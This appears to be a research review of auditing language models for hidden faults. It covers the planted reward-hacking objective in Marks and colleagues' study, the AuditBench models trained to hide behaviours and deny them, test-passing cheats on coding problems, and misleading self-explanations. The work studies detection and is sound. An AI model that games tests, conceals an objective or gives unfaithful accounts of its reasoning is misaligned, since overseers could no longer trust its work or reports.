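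Some people may need a fresh decision sooner than they need an explanation. The CJEU treats an explanation as preparation for a challenge, so CK must understand the decision before she can dispute it. For a patient who needs treatment this week, a second doctor who examines her afresh may be more useful than an account of what the first doctor's software did. The GDPR also gives people the right to have a human intervene in many automated decisions. An employee who looked at CK's payslips could have decided in an afternoon whether she could afford €10 a month, even if D&B never explained its score. CK would then have had her phone, but the next customer with a wrong score would have had to request a separate review.

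## Auditing a language model

A fresh review can correct one customer's score, but it leaves the scoring system unchanged. An auditor looks for faults that affect everyone. When the system is a language model, she may want to know whether it has learned unwanted behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. Asking the model isn't a reliable test, because it may also have learned to deny the behaviour.

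### A planted objective

Researchers can test audit methods by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether people can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by training a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

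Sparse autoencoders are one tool for looking inside such a model. As the model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to break each list into a few "features". Each feature tends to be active on a particular kind of text, so researchers can label it (for example, "criticism of government regulation").

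Karvonen, Ong and colleagues report in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) that tools that read activations have clearly helped auditors of deliberately altered models. They say that a simple strategy works on the models from the 2025 exercise: looking for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the prompt. For instance, if a user asks for a poem and features about scoring systems become active, the auditor has a lead to investigate.

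A result from four teams and one hidden objective can't show how much any single tool contributed. Teams differ in skill, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the search with different tools. Several later studies therefore used language models as auditors.

### More information than the judge could use

Guo and colleagues applied their method for valuing explanations to a smaller audit. They trained one model on online comments that included toxic ones and another on comments that did not. In each test, a judge saw a piece of text, one model's response to it, and up to five of the most important features, each with a short description. The judge had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The language model Qwen3-14B replaced human judges and also wrote the descriptions.

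| Features shown | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

An ideal reasoner would have gained far more from the features than Qwen3-14B did. The first three features contained nearly all the useful information, so the fourth and fifth would have added little for an ideal reasoner. They still helped Qwen3-14B, perhaps by making clearer a pattern that it had not detected in the first three.

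Guo and colleagues' proof that an ideal reasoner needs no explanation may not apply to an audit, because the auditor is trying to learn about the model itself. Two models can produce the same harmless sentence with different features active inside them, so examining those features can help even an ideal reasoner.

A gain of 0.04 per text may also be worth more than it seems, since a real auditor can examine many texts from the same model. If she is right about each text with probability $p$ and goes with the majority of $n$ verdicts, where $n$ is odd, she is right with probability

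$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that features raise $p$ from 0.50 to 0.54. Her final verdict would then be right 79% of the time with 101 texts and over 99% of the time with 1,001. This assumes her mistakes are independent, which is optimistic, because someone who misreads a feature once will probably misread it again.

### Fifty-six altered models

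Sheshadri and colleagues tested audit tools on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training procedures for each behaviour, which made 56 models. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. This tool required no access to the model's internals. It used a helper model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

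Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. Another tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3%. The altered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some of the models gave answers sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. For one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 8 of 16 when it was also given the autoencoder's features. Features about AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

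In another case, the agent failed to follow up on useful features. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it could see. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". Qwen3-14B showed a similar weakness when it got little from features that contained nearly everything it needed.

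The 58.0% figure depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document brought out what they had learned in training. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against revealing their behaviours, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models best resembles one that has developed a fault by accident.

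### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that no researcher had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI agent pick out surprising responses and look for the cause by editing the prompt. For example, when given a short piece of code, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of the function randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts, when the true range was 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once in 30 attempts. The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

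Experiments like this one tested interpretability tools. A language model acting as the predictor received the original exchange and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the three tools improved its predictions. This held for two audited models and for predictors from three companies.

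Karvonen and colleagues explain that these tools do better with planted faults because narrow training leaves concepts inside a model that don't belong in the conversation, and an auditor can notice them. When a fault arises naturally, its cause is usually something in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. The tools nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit made a difference. An auditor who has read the code already knows that it contains the words "max" and "min" and needs to know whether they affect the model's behaviour.

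For this purpose, the best explanation came from changing the prompt and running the model again, which cost about one or two dollars per investigation. This method answers Woodward's question of what would have happened if things had been different. The predictors could not use it, because it would have given them the answer.

The tools might still be useful when a simple edit can't answer an auditor's question, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues treat their result as a bad sign for such cases too, because a tool that fails when researchers can check its answers is hard to trust otherwise.

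### Predicting a model from its own reasons

Language models can also explain themselves in words, which requires no special tools. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these self-explanations help predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and recorded each model's answer and explanation. They then took a similar case from the same dataset that differed in at most two respects, such as the patient's age. Five predictor models guessed how the original model would answer the new question, once without its earlier explanation and once with it.

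The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation has produced a third of the possible 30-point improvement. Across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, self-explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

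However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the vehicle continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the vehicle swerve, so the men died both times. An auditor who relied on the stated principle would have had no reason to suspect that sex affected the decision.

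This doesn't mean that models generally hide social bias. When Mayne and colleagues examined predictions of people's income, explanations became more misleading when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. They think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant information. But explanations were least informative about moral dilemmas, giving only 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for diabetes. The models in this study also had no clear incentive to conceal anything, unlike a model that has learned to hide an objective.

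People seem to benefit much less than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that GPT-4 went on to apply. They did harm when they included a persuasive detail that had no effect on the next answer, which led some volunteers to abandon a correct prediction.

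In the same study, two language models acting as judges gained roughly 15 and 31 percentage points on average. Part of the difference may be due to the scoring, because the judges could decline to guess. Even so, the human volunteers and a model judge made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Results from model judges, including those of Guo and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to how well human auditors would do. They are more relevant when the auditor is an AI agent, as in *AuditBench*.

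Researchers also disagree about whether a model has information about itself that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues replaced some self-explanations with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The self-explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher on the team's measure of informativeness, and the team attributes this difference to self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

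These findings are compatible. A model that explains its answer will probably mention considerations it tends to give weight to, and the same tendencies will affect its next answer. Its explanation can therefore be more informative than another model's, even if the model has no access to its own workings. An auditor can use the explanation as evidence of the model's general tendencies, but should not treat it as a record of how the model reached a particular answer.

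In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that usefulness complements faithfulness but can't replace it, because no one can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer. This suits a radiologist, who can check a stated reason against the scan, but not an auditor, who needs to know why the model acted as it did. For example, she can't learn why GPT-5.2 swerved from an argument for not intervening, even if the argument is sound.

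### Should researchers judge interpretability by its uses?

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability work by the decisions and interventions it enables. They call such work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability research. They define an action as a decision that a person would not have made without the insight.

Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action. Saying that a finding "could inform safety research" is vague, while a method with full instructions is concrete. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. The advice to look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt is fairly concrete, and researchers have validated it for planted faults but not for faults that arise naturally.

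To show that the field falls short, Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described them as insufficiently actionable. This is weak evidence, because the papers came from people who had chosen a workshop on that theme, and one reviewer's complaint was enough for a paper to count. They also cite a study of citations, which found that other researchers mostly use interpretability papers for their ideas and rarely credit them with changes to how they train or test models. Their best evidence is the benchmark AxBench, in which prompting or retraining a model often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. They therefore want interpretability researchers to compare their methods with such ordinary alternatives. Sheshadri and colleagues made this kind of comparison for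 audits and found that the ordinary alternatives worked better.

Orgad and colleagues also answer several objections. They count both safety and better performance as legitimate goals, although some researchers think that only safety matters and that better performance could be harmful. Other researchers doubt that interpretability can compete with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence, but they point to some successes and note that the field is young.

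The most serious objection is that useful discoveries often come from research with no practical aim. *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), David Bau's response to Neel Nanda's call for "pragmatic interpretability", uses the history of Venetian glassmaking to defend such research. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. One of their own examples supports him. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that retrieves stored associations. They didn't recommend any action, but other researchers later built on the idea to develop ways of editing what a model has learned without retraining it.

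Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't expect all research to be immediately useful and only want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible. But they also complain that journals and conferences accept papers with no demonstrated application. If reviewers start to reward applications, researchers will have less reason to do work like Geva's.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* offers a better compromise by allowing projects driven by curiosity but asking researchers to check the results on a test task, such as finding a model's hidden goal or predicting which changes to a prompt will stop unwanted behaviour. Researchers then have to show that a discovery is real without having to foresee how anyone will use it. The choice of task still matters, because a method that finds planted goals may miss faults that arose naturally.

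*For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025) raises a more political objection. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and the paper warns that the team's discoveries may only help a company patch its product and train the next one. It argues that interpreting language models can't only be about optimising outcomes. Orgad and colleagues' definition does not address this objection, because it accepts any goal outside interpretability research, including profit.

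Nyrup and Robinson's pragmatic criterion resembles Orgad and colleagues' proposal but is broader, because it counts inferences as well as actions. Suppose a company will release a model unless it thinks the chance of a hidden objective is above 20%. Before an audit it puts the chance at 10%, and afterwards, for good reasons, at 2%. Both estimates are below 20%, so the audit doesn't change the company's decision to release the model. Nyrup and Robinson could still call the auditor's explanation good, because it enabled a valuable inference. Orgad and colleagues mention better-calibrated trust as a possible benefit, but that is a change in belief, which fits awkwardly with their definition of an action.

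The same difficulty arises in calculating the audit's value. Guo and colleagues' method can also score beliefs, but it scores each belief by the payoff of the action it would justify, so 10% and 2% get the same score. Squared error, for example, would distinguish them. If the model has no hidden objective, the company's squared error falls from $0.10^2 = 0.01$ to $0.02^2 = 0.0004$.

Counting inferences could make the criterion too lenient, since almost any finding about a model lets someone infer something. Researchers can avoid this by requiring a prediction that could be wrong. For example, someone who claims to understand why Gemma misread the code should be able to predict what will happen when "max" is changed to "upper" and "min" to "lower". The mistake came back when Karvonen and colleagues made these changes.
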